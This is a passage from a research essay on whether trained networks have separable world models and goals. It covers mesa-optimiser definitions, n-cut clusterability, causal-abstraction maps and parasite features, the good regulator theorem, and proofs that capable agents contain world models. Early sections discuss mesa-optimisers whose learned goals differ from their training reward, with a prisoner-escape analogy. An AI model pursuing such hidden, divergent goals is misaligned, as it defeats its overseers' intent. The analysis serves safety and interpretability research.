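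A well-known definition in AI safety also refers to internal structure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance as an alternative.

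By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimiser, although it reliably keeps water in the bottle. Its designer searched through possible designs for one that would hold water, but the cap itself does not search. Hubinger and colleagues contrast the mesa-objective with the behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of the system's behaviour. They accept that even a brick arguably has a behavioural objective, but this may just be the trivial evaluator, which they call "neither interesting nor useful". They avoid the triviality objection by requiring an optimiser to contain both a search and an objective.

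Their definition is weaker than Wentworth's because it doesn't mention a world model or require the objective to be replaceable. The modified System B, which stores a score for each action in each row, arguably meets it, because it picks the action with the highest score and the scores are explicit in the table. But giving the system another goal would mean rewriting the table row by row. Wentworth excludes this system by requiring a search process to accept a fairly wide range of goals.

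Matthew Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argues that the definition leaves out too much. He imagines a simple network that collects keys in a maze by following the wall until it sees a key and then heading for it. The network selects only at the very end, when it takes the action with the highest output, and Barnett doesn't count this as optimising, though an observer might think the network was a planner trying to collect as many keys as possible. Such a network could still go badly wrong if its designers wanted something other than keys. He also thinks that humans don't meet the definition, because we usually consider three or four options at most and rely on habits and rules of thumb for the rest.

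Several replies concern the word "explicitly". One commenter asked why an objective encoded in the connections of a brain should not count as explicit. Barnett answered that information is explicit only if it is easy to extract, and he predicted that nobody would easily extract a coherent reward function from a human brain. This makes the definition depend on the available tools, so a network could become an optimiser when researchers invented a better way to read it. The swap test suggests a more stable reading, in which an objective is explicit if replacing it would make the system pursue the new one just as competently. The system either has this property or lacks it, even if nobody yet knows how to make the replacement.

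Another commenter pointed out that people do search explicitly some of the time, and compared three prisoners. Alice plans her escape all day, Bob spends an hour a day on it, and Carol never thinks about it but would walk out through an open door. Bob lives much as Carol does, but a prison designer should group him with Alice. Likewise, a system might meet the definition in only a small part of what it does, and that part could still matter a great deal.

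A co-author of the original paper was willing to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, but wanted to keep the claim that a trained system's goals can differ from the reward used to train it. The co-author noted that this second claim makes sense even on the intentional stance. Hubinger and colleagues had already written that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. These concessions weaken the case for treating modularity as the only way to have a goal. Modularity could still be the condition under which people can find a system's goal and replace it, as some safety proposals would require.

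### Measuring how far a network divides

Nobody gives a trained network a list of its parts, so researchers need a way to look for them. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat the network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and each connection is a line whose weight is the absolute value of the connection's strength. They divide the neurons into k clusters X₁ to X_k and calculate the normalised cut, or n-cut:

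n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total weight of the connections between cluster i and the rest of the network. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the connection weights of each neuron in the cluster, so a connection between two of these neurons counts twice.

Suppose a network has two clusters. The connections within each cluster have a total weight of 9, and the connections between the clusters have a total weight of 2. Each cluster has a volume of 9 + 9 + 2 = 20, because internal connections are counted once at each end. The n-cut is therefore 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. Dividing by the number of clusters gives 0.1, which is the probability that a connection leads out of its cluster if we pick a cluster at random and then pick one of its connection ends in proportion to weight. A low n-cut therefore means that the clusters are weakly connected to each other relative to their volume.

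Finding the best division is too slow for a large network, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, a standard method, to find a good one, usually with 12 clusters. They also randomly shuffle the weights within each layer and repeat the calculation. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions, the difference must come from how its weights are arranged.

They tested networks that classify images. In one set of experiments, they trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, using dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and then pruning, which removed 90 per cent of the connections. All ten networks had a lower n-cut than any of their 320 shuffled versions. The next table gives the average n-cuts divided by the number of clusters.

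| Clusters | Chance of leaving the cluster, trained | Chance of leaving the cluster, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are not large. With ten clusters, two thirds of the connection weight still leads out of the average cluster, so the parts are hardly "mostly isolated". When Filan and colleagues looked for just two clusters, the number we would want for a model and an evaluator, none of the networks was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled versions. An image classifier has no obvious need for either part, so this is only weak evidence about systems that act.

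Another experiment tested where clusters come from. Networks were trained to take a picture of two digits side by side and output the last digit of their sum, which a network could do by reading each half separately and combining the results at the end. In a comparison task, both halves showed the same digit and the network had to name it. Networks trained on sums were more clusterable relative to their shuffled versions than those trained on the comparison task, but their actual n-cuts were no lower. This gives some support to the idea that separate computations produce separate clusters.

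The results for more complicated images depend on how the networks were trained. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of the paper, reports that only one of ten networks trained on small colour photographs was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions, and that five were less clusterable than all their shuffled versions. Filan and colleagues later got reliable clustering on these photographs by using both dropout and pruning, though they note that pruning is not standard practice. Well-known networks that others had trained on a much larger collection of photographs were also more clusterable than their shuffled versions.

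Designers can also encourage clusters during training. In small pruned networks, adding a penalty lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but accuracy on new images fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent.

The 2020 paper uses "clusterable" and "modular" more or less interchangeably. The 2021 paper is more cautious and says only that its results give hope that networks are "also in some sense modular". The caution is justified, because the n-cut depends only on weights and doesn't measure what a cluster does. In many networks, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it can change the n-cut while leaving every output the same.

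The n-cut also measures something different from Wentworth's boundary. If an evaluator received a single number from the world model through one very strong connection, the n-cut would count the two as closely tied, even though that number could screen off the rest of the model. Many weak connections, meanwhile, could together carry a lot of information. A low n-cut may help researchers decide where to look, but they would still need the swap test to show that one part predicts and another ranks.

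### An agent that never finishes its world model

Alex Flint, in a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, describes an agent that mixes modelling and planning so thoroughly that it never stores a finished world model. It starts with some plan and repeats three steps:

1. Sample some possible world models.
2. Work out how well each one fits the evidence.
3. For each sampled model, adjust the plan slightly in the direction that would do better if that model were true, with larger adjustments for models that fit better.

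In symbols, each round changes the plan π to

π + η Σ w(m) ∇U(π, m)

where the sum is over the sampled models m, w(m) is how well m fits the evidence, U(π, m) is how well the plan would do if m were true, ∇ gives the direction in which U rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step.

Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 3, the charger is in cell 5, and the robot doesn't know whether its motor is reversed. Its experience so far makes a normal motor nine times as likely as a reversed one. A more conventional agent would first work out that the motor is normal with probability 0.9 and then choose "right". Flint's agent instead keeps sampling the two possibilities. Each time it samples a normal motor, it moves its plan towards "right", and each time it samples a reversed motor, it moves its plan a ninth as far towards "left". After many rounds it also settles on "right", but its memory never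 contains the figure 0.9 or a conclusion about the motor.

Flint argues that such an agent will eventually reach the same plan as one with separate parts, though it will generally need more computation. If so, every neatly divided agent has an undivided counterpart that plans equally well, so the best agents cannot all be neatly divided. He adds that someone with only the machine code might find it very difficult to tell the model from the planning.

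Q Home doubted that the agent had done without a separate model, because it still seems to need some modelling independent of its planning to find the world models that fit the evidence, even if it stores only the plan. This is a good reply to the algorithm as Flint states it, since the function w scores models against the evidence without using the goal, and U scores plans without using the evidence. If an engineer replaced U with a function that rewards distance from the charger and left w and the sampling unchanged, the robot would learn to move away from the charger. Flint's agent therefore passes the swap test, and it is a counterexample only to the stricter requirement that a system store its world model in one place.

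Flint suspects he could entangle the two parts further, until it would be very hard to say objectively that the agent was forming a world model at all, but he doesn't show how. He also says it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version of his agent must keep modelling and planning separate. Such a proof would explain why training might favour separate parts even though they are not strictly necessary.

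Flint also asked whether a single system that steered the world without a model or planning would disprove the conjecture. Wentworth replied that it could in principle, but that on seeing such a system he might decide the problem description was missing something. He wants a disproof to show that nothing basically like the claim is true. This standard is reasonable for a conjecture that still lacks an exact statement and is only about what is very likely in large systems. But the standard also makes it hard to know in advance what evidence would count against the conjecture.

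### Parts that share neurons

A network may also keep its model and evaluator separate in function while storing both in the same neurons. Suppose two neurons carry a predicted cell p and its score s in mixed form:

u = p + s

v = p − s

When the predicted cell p is 4 and the score s is −1, neuron u is 3 and neuron v is 5. Each neuron depends on both p and s, so the neurons can't be divided into one for the prediction and one for the score. But p is always (u + v)/2, and s is always (u − v)/2. An experimenter can therefore raise the score from −1 to 1 by adding 2 to u and subtracting 2 from v. This makes u 5 and v 3, and the predicted cell is still 4.

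The variables that Geiger and other researchers found by rotating the coordinates were similarly spread over neurons. The n-cut would miss parts like these because it assigns each neuron to a single cluster. A search for separable parts therefore has to consider directions in the network's activity as well as groups of neurons.

Clean separation is impossible if a network represents more quantities than it has neurons, a condition researchers call superposition. For example, two neurons could represent three quantities as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If an experimenter then raises one quantity by 1, the readings of the other two fall by 0.5. This interference may be tolerable if the network seldom uses two of the quantities at once. But an engineer who edits such a network's goal may also change some of its predictions, so she would have to check how much they changed.

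These cases support a version of the criterion that identifies parts by whether they can be changed separately, whichever neurons they occupy. The drawback is that experimenters have to choose the coordinates. Limiting them to rotations makes it hard to invent parts that are not there, but with an unrestricted choice they could build the separation into the description themselves.

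## Whether the causal criterion becomes trivial too

The causal criterion also depends on a choice of coordinates, because its tests use a map between a network's internal states and an algorithm's variables. If someone could always find a map under which a network's internals matched the description "predicts outcomes and ranks them", intervening on the network would not rebut the triviality objection.

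Even a simple translation can produce a variable that nobody built into a system. The matching algorithm has a variable P for whether the first two pictures match and a variable Q for whether the last two match, and it answers "yes" if P and Q are equal. Geiger and colleagues describe another system that computes P, works out the answer R directly from all four pictures, and outputs R. It has no variable for Q, but we can define one, because Q is 1 exactly when P and R are equal. To force Q to 1, we set R to the value of P, and the system then gives the answer the matching algorithm would give.

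Each pair of values for P and R corresponds to exactly one pair for P and Q, so this translation loses no information. Geiger and colleagues count it as a legitimate way to describe the same system with different variables. That seems reasonable here, because the new variable is a very simple function of the old ones. Allowing such translations becomes a problem when the function can be as complicated as we like.

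### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation map may be any one-to-one function, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. We could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
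2. Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, there is some pattern of activity for each possible answer that would make the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer to every input.

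None of these assumptions requires the network to compute anything resembling the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues also argue that the assumptions are realistic. They prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, keep all inputs distinct with probability 1 when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding. The assumption about answers is less secure because a language model may be unable to produce certain words, but earlier research suggests that this is rare.

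The matching task shows how the proof works. A translation map rewrites a layer's activity in new coordinates, with a separate coordinate for each variable of the algorithm. To intervene, an experimenter replaces one coordinate with its value from another run, converts the result back into activity, and runs the rest of the network from there.

With four pictures coded as 0 or 1, there are 16 possible inputs, which we can number so that 0, 0, 0, 0 is input 1 and 1, 1, 1, 0 is input 15. Each input produces a different pattern of activity in the layer, so we can choose a map that turns each pattern into three coordinates, all equal to the input's number. Input 15 becomes (15, 15, 15). The first coordinate stands for P, the second stands for Q, and the third is the spare. To find the value of P or Q, we look up the input with that coordinate's number and work out the value ourselves.

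Now we run the network on input 15 and copy the coordinate for Q from input 1, which gives (15, 1, 15). No ordinary run produces this triple, so we can choose which pattern of activity it maps back to. The algorithm would take P from input 15 and Q from input 1. Both are 1, so it would answer "yes", and we pick a pattern that makes the network do the same.

There are 16³ = 4,096 possible triples, and only 16 occur in ordinary runs. We can handle the other 4,080 in the same way. In the theorem, a neuron's activity can be any real number, so infinitely many patterns lead to each answer and we never have to reuse one. The map is therefore one-to-one, and the network passes every test. The full proof repeats this layer by layer. It also covers infinite lists of inputs, because there are more real numbers than any list can contain.

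In this construction, the map contains all the answers that the algorithm would give under intervention. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to output both "yes" and "no". The map closely resembles the trivial evaluator, which contained the whole policy. Chalmers tried to block a similar construction by requiring a separate physical region for each component of a state. Here the variables have separate coordinates, but only after a translation that writes the whole input into each coordinate.

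This would make the causal criterion useless as a test for a world model and an evaluator. Suppose someone built System B, the lookup table for the corridor robot, as a network with enough layers and neurons to meet the assumptions. Under an unrestricted map, it would implement System A's algorithm of predicting and ranking. So would System C, whatever its training had produced.

### Networks that have learned nothing

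The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To see what happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The simplest used individual neurons. The second, the usual choice in this kind of research, was a linear map that rotates or reflects the coordinates. The most flexible was a small neural network whose computation can be reversed.

They measured success by interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does after the matching intervention. They calculated it on examples they had not used to train the map.

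One task was a harder version of the matching task, with a list of four numbers in place of each picture. A small three-layer network learned it almost perfectly. With linear maps, an algorithm that computes P and Q fitted the early layers much better than the third, which on its own would suggest that the network works out P and Q early and then combines them. But with the non-linear map, the algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the apparent location of P and Q depended on the choice of map.

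The non-linear map also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. As training went on, simpler maps became more accurate too.

No map worked for one algorithm, which copies the first list of numbers into a variable and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent even with the non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues found that the network's activity seems to contain the first list, and they suspect that their map was too small to use it. This is plausible, because after each intervention the map would have to make the network compare a new first list with the old second one. So even a fairly flexible map can fail, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect one exists when its assumptions hold.

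The other task used Pythia, a set of language models whose developers saved copies at many stages of training. For example, given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm uses a single inner variable to record whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then outputs the other name. The experiments covered models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only those with at least 160 million learned the task.

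The non-linear map reached 100 per cent accuracy on models of every size with random weights. It was less accurate on the two smallest models after full training, when they still could not do the task. So by this measure, an untrained model could look more like the algorithm than a trained one.

A model that can't do the task can score 100 per cent because the measure counts the runs in which an experimenter has intervened. The map can supply the right answers in those runs, even though the model gives wrong ones without intervention. These results are in one way stronger than the theorem, because random models do not meet its fifth assumption. They are also easier to guard against, since a researcher can check whether the model does the task by itself.

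Sutter and colleagues say the theorem relies on an extreme form of overfitting, in which the map is tailored to the exact cases used to build it. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs. In most of the experiments, the maps worked on new examples. But when the training and test sentences for the giving task had no names in common, the map's accuracy on the test sentences was low. The map apparently relied on particular names rather than a general way to find the giver.

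The restriction to linear maps looks better in these experiments. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model started to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. The largest non-linear map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage, even before training, while the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's. Sutter and colleagues find it tempting to conclude that the linear map is therefore closer to the truth, but say they cannot justify this formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that these maps can also learn part of the task.

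Allowing only linear maps could mean missing variables that a network uses, because networks may store some information non-linearly. Researchers have found language models that represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. But more complex maps may find variables that a network doesn't use, and no established principle determines how complex a map should be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they advise researchers to decide case by case.

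### Spurious features with linear maps

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead, even though they can't hold a long table of answers. A parasite feature joins two unrelated directions in a network's activity, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output. When an experimenter intervenes on the combination, the property seems to control the output.

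The first example is an imaginary English language model that chooses "is" or "are" to agree with the subject, where one direction in some layer controls this choice. Suppose we add a neuron to that layer that is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and give it no outgoing connections. The neuron can't affect anything later in the network, so the model behaves exactly as before. It still continues both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" with "is".

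Consider the false claim that the model uses "is" for men and "are" for women. Call the value of the extra neuron g and the value along the verb direction n, and suppose that the model uses "are" when n is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so let n be −0.5 for each. A rotation by 45 degrees gives new coordinates proportional to g + n and n − g. We then run the model on the man and copy g + n from the woman:

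| Run | g | n | g + n | n − g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | is |
| The woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | is |
| The man, with g + n from the woman | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |

The verb changes to "are", as the false claim implies. If we copy in the opposite direction, n falls to −1.5 and the verb stays singular. The intervention seems to show that gender controls the verb, although the only neuron we added for gender has no effect on anything. Our choice of coordinates introduced the gender difference into the verb direction.

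In real networks nobody adds such a neuron, but many directions may separate inputs by properties that the network doesn't use for the task at hand. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can then build a parasite feature under fairly mild conditions. If we intervene on one coordinate of a linear map, the new activity is

h′ = h_b + ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ w

Here h_b is the activity in the run we change, and h_s is the activity in the run we copy from. The inner product ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ is the difference between them along the direction r, and the intervention adds this amount along the direction w. To build a parasite feature, we choose r so that activity along it varies with the property, such as gender, and w so that adding activity along it changes the output, such as the verb.

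The main condition is that inputs sharing the property lie close together along r, compared with the distance between the two groups. Otherwise, copying from one masculine subject to another might also change the verb. With a rotation, r and w must be the same direction, so the map cannot amplify a small difference. Parasite features are still possible, but only if the two groups lie further apart.

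Two experiments looked for parasite features in real language models. They used rotations and a slightly more flexible type of map, which rotates the whole layer and then applies a linear map to just two of its coordinates.

The first experiment tested the false rule about gender and verbs. Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs. Their main model was a Pythia model with a billion parameters, which is good at ordinary agreement. The more flexible maps had a strong effect in many layers, while rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

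Results from two other models were mixed. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5b, the more flexible map multiplied the odds of the targeted verb form by about 17 on average, and rotation multiplied them by about 8. In GPT2-Medium, both multiplied them by about 12. This may mean rotations alone can find parasite features in some models, though Sutter and colleagues leave the question open.

Nobody would seriously propose the gender rule, so finding it does no harm. The second experiment is more worrying because it concerns a variable researchers had good reason to expect. When people add 27 and 64, the units add up to 11, so they carry a 1 to the tens and get 91. A model that adds in this way should have a variable for whether to carry. If an experimenter runs the model on 27 + 64 but replaces this variable's value with the one from a run on 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, the model should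 answer 81.

Llama 3.1 8B gets about 99 per cent of two-digit sums right, but earlier researchers had failed to find a carry variable in it with rotations. Sutter and colleagues trained the more flexible maps on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested them on 1,000 others. They found a feature in layer 20 that seemed to do exactly what a carry variable should. Three further checks suggest that it is a parasite:

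- They moved the model's activity to many points in the plane of the two coordinates. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of this plane, but the answer changed along the other. In a similar test of genuine agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs, the two directions could line up.
- They removed both coordinates from the layer. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12 per cent on average.
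- They trained new maps to make the carry feature change the answer by some other amount, from 1 to 9. Every amount worked, with an accuracy of at least 96.6 per cent.

I find the last check the most convincing. In ordinary addition, a carry changes the answer by 10, never by 3. If the same method can just as easily find a carry variable worth 3, its success with 10 is little evidence of how the model adds. The removal test is weaker evidence, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The checks also don't prove that the model has no carry variable, since it might store one in a non-linear form.

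The definition of a parasite feature is also open to argument, because it requires the two directions to be causally unrelated in the model's normal operation, and this has no exact definition. Sutter and colleagues offer two signs that directions are causally unrelated: the two properties are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect where the output changes along the other. Any English speaker knows whether gender and verb number are related, but nobody knows nearly as much about how a network would predict and rank the results of its actions, so a parasitic evaluator could be much harder to recognise.

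### Does a decomposition also have to predict?

Geiger and colleagues argue that these issues are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. They already hold that an explanation tells us what would happen if things were different. This suggests a way to respond to the theorem. We could accept that a network implements every algorithm it can be mapped to, but call a decomposition explanatory only if it also predicts what the network will do on new inputs and after further learning.

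The map built from numbered inputs would fail this requirement. If we had built it for only 15 of the 16 inputs in the matching task, it would cover all 15³ = 3,375 triples made from those inputs. The missing input adds 721 triples, 720 of which arise only from interventions. The map has no answer for any of them until we work out each one and add it. The trivial evaluator had the same defect. The map for the giving task that failed on unfamiliar names had apparently learned something similar.

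However, testing on new inputs alone does not expose every parasite feature. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map to make the answer depend on whether the noun was about entertainment or food, when it should depend on the adjectives. When they tested the map on nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, the interventions still made the targeted answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other one.

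The false rules about gender and sentiment fail if we also check what the model does without intervention. The gender rule implies that the model will write "the woman are", and it doesn't. The carry feature still passes, because a model that adds in some other way gives the same sums as one that carries correctly. To expose the problem, researchers had to try variants that should have failed and check what happened when they removed the feature.

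Further learning might provide another test. Suppose researchers find what seem to be predictions and scores in System C, then briefly train it to wait in cell 3. If the scores are real, the simplest change would be to raise the score of cell 3 and leave the predictions alone. Researchers could check for this change with the map they already have. If the map had only recorded the old network's answers, they would have no reason to expect it to work after the training. A failure would be harder to interpret, since training can also rearrange variables that were real.

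Requiring prediction brings the causal criterion closer to Dennett's, so the causal criterion loses much of its apparent advantage of avoiding judgements about which descriptions are useful.

Dennett's criterion requires a description to predict only behaviour, while the causal criterion also requires it to predict correctly what happens when someone overwrites an internal state. The causal criterion can therefore still distinguish System A from System B, provided that nobody uses a map filled with answers. It remains the stricter test, although it relies on predictive success to separate good maps from bad ones.

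### The free choice in each criterion

All three criteria depend on a choice that somebody has to make, and each becomes trivial if that choice is permissive enough.

| Criterion | What someone has to choose | Choice that makes it trivial | What can test the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | The prior weights on goals and devices | One equally likely goal for every policy | Behaviour in new situations |
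| Causal | The class of translation maps | Every one-to-one function | Interventions on new inputs, and on false algorithms |
| Modularity | The partition into parts | Any coordinates | Swaps that nobody used to find the parts |

More evidence can often correct a bad prior. In the corridor, an observer who started at 1,000 to 1 against agents ended at about 6 to 1 in favour. Each new situation in which the robot headed for the charger would triple the odds, so two more would raise them to about 53 to 1.

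Collecting more of the same data is less likely to correct a bad choice of maps. A parasite feature can pass thousands of interventions because the two directions it joins both exist. Before researchers turned to interventions, they had a similar debate about probes, which are models trained to read a variable from a network's activity. Some proposed penalizing a probe for its complexity, for example by counting the bits needed to describe it. Researchers could penalize translation maps in the same way, but the count would depend on the description language, as it did for Armstrong and Mindermann's planners and rewards.

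Choosing the parts is also largely a matter of choosing a translation. In the system that stores P and the answer R, we can change P and hold R fixed, which changes Q. If we instead describe the system by P and Q, we can change P and hold Q fixed, which changes R. Whether P and Q are separate parts of this system therefore depends on which description we start from. A modularity test has the same problem with maps as the causal criterion, although it also requires the parts to work in new combinations, so a bad choice has more chances to fail.

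There may be no neutral choice in any of these cases, but researchers can measure how permissive a given choice is. They can apply the same class of maps to a network with random weights, or look for a variable that nobody thinks is there, such as a carry worth 3. If the method succeeds almost as well in these tests, its original success is weak evidence. Similarly, an observer can check how often her list of goals fits a robot that moves at random, and how often her method for identifying parts finds a separate evaluator in a lookup table.

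## What competent behaviour proves about internal structure

Only someone with access to a system's internals can test a translation map or carry out an intervention. Everyone else, including most users of a company's private model, can only observe what the system does. Several researchers have tried to prove that some kinds of good performance are impossible without a world model. If such a proof succeeds, an observer can infer from behaviour alone that a system has a world model, without choosing a class of maps.

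### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, made an early and influential attempt. A regulator in their sense is anything that responds to events so as to control an outcome, such as a hunter shooting at a pheasant that flies past. The event in the system, S, and the regulator's response, R, together determine the outcome, Z. A successful regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

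H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is 0 if the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied.

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to the same event in the same way. Suppose a regulator responds to an event sometimes in one way and sometimes in another. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, always using the one with the more common outcome would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator was not the best possible. If they lead to the same outcome, dropping one of them makes the regulator simpler without making it less successful.

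Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because a function maps each event in the system to a response. They concluded that the brain, so far as it succeeds in keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment. But a constant function, which gives the same response to every event, also meets their definition. Suppose the corridor robot starts in a random cell and makes four moves, and the outcome is the cell where it finishes. A robot that always moves left always finishes in cell 1, so the entropy of the outcome is 0, the lowest possible. By the theorem's standard, this robot is a model of the corridor even though it ignores its observations.

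Most of the grounds for this criticism are in the paper itself. Conant and Ashby compare many things called models, from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map, and find no natural boundary between models and everything else. They admit it might seem that one could "make practically any assertion one likes" and make it true by adjusting the definitions, though they believe their own definition is worth having. They also accept that some of the most successful regulators are not models, because they vary their responses for no benefit. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, writes that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics.

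The original theorem also assumes that the regulator can observe the whole state of the system. Harwood (2025) removes this assumption in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. His regulator might observe only the first five digits of a ten-digit string, and chance may also affect the outcome. He proves that a good regulator responds differently to two observations only if they imply different probabilities for the state of the system. For example, if a red lamp and an orange lamp are equally good evidence that the charger is in cell 5, a good regulator responds to both in the same way. It therefore acts as if it first worked out how likely each state is and then acted on those probabilities alone.

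This is closer to what people mean by modelling, and Wentworth had already proved a similar result for regulators that maximise expected utility. Entropy is harder to handle because outcomes that are predictable after each signal can still be unpredictable overall. For example, if a robot always ends in cell 1 after one signal and in cell 5 after another, its outcomes are as varied as the signals. The best response to one observation can therefore depend on the responses to others.

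Harwood points out that all these theorems describe a regulator's behaviour, not how it is built. A lookup table with the same entry for red and orange lamps meets his condition perfectly.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, set a higher standard for what counts as a model, one that a constant function would not meet. They define a world model as a set of numbers that approximate the environment's transition probabilities, the probabilities of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. They prove that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent can recover such numbers from its choices.

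The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent can see the current state.

A basic goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of basic goals, and its depth, n, is the number of basic goals in the sequence. A goal may also allow alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot could succeed either by repairing a machine through a fixed series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault, and would have to judge which was more likely to work.

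The agent is a goal-conditioned policy. Richens and colleagues assume that it does reasonably well on every goal up to depth n:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

If δ = 0.2, for instance, the agent succeeds at least 80 per cent as often as the best possible agent. This condition, called a regret bound, concerns only competence, so the agent need not have consistent preferences or any particular design.

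### How a bet reveals a probability

The proof works by offering the agent pairs of bets. Suppose the robot has a worn motor and is in a five-cell corridor without a lamp or charger. When it tries to go right from cell 3, it reaches cell 4 with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays in cell 3. We can find this probability from the robot's first move alone.

In both bets, the robot has to go to cell 3 and try to move right, ten times over. It wins the first bet if it reaches cell 4 at most k times, and the second if it reaches cell 4 more than k times. It takes the first bet by opening with "right" and the second by opening with "left". The opening move doesn't affect its chances, because it can always get back to cell 3.

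| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

As k increases, the best possible robot switches from the second bet to the first when k reaches 7. Dividing 7 by the number of attempts gives an estimate of 0.7, which happens to be exactly right here. A less capable robot's choices give a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the robot may take any bet at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then take either bet when k is 6 or 7, so it might first switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

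More attempts make the estimate more accurate. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the opening move adds one, so ten attempts give a depth of 21. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the worn motor and a robot with δ = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.2 with ten attempts and 0.02 with a thousand. With a thousand attempts, the error is at most 0.05 even for a robot that might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails. The exception is rare events, where a small absolute error can be many times larger than the probability itself.

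The theorem does not apply to agents that only look one step ahead. An optimal robot asked to get from cell 3 to cell 4 in a single step goes right whether this works 70 per cent of the time or 10 per cent, because it only needs to know which action is best. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent cannot be used to bound any single transition probability. The agent may still contain a world model. System A, for example, looks one step ahead and has one by construction. The theorem gives a condition under which a world model must be recoverable from behaviour, so systems that don't meet it may or may not have one.

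### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random exploration, from 500 to 10,000 steps. They then recovered the transition probabilities by offering the agents bets. The next table gives the average error for three amounts of experience.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 100 | Goals up to depth 600 |
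|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 3,000 | 0.097 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped much more when the agents had more experience, as one would expect, since questioning can't extract information that an agent never acquired. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption for any δ below 1. The procedure still worked well, and the average error fell at about the rate the theorem would suggest as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

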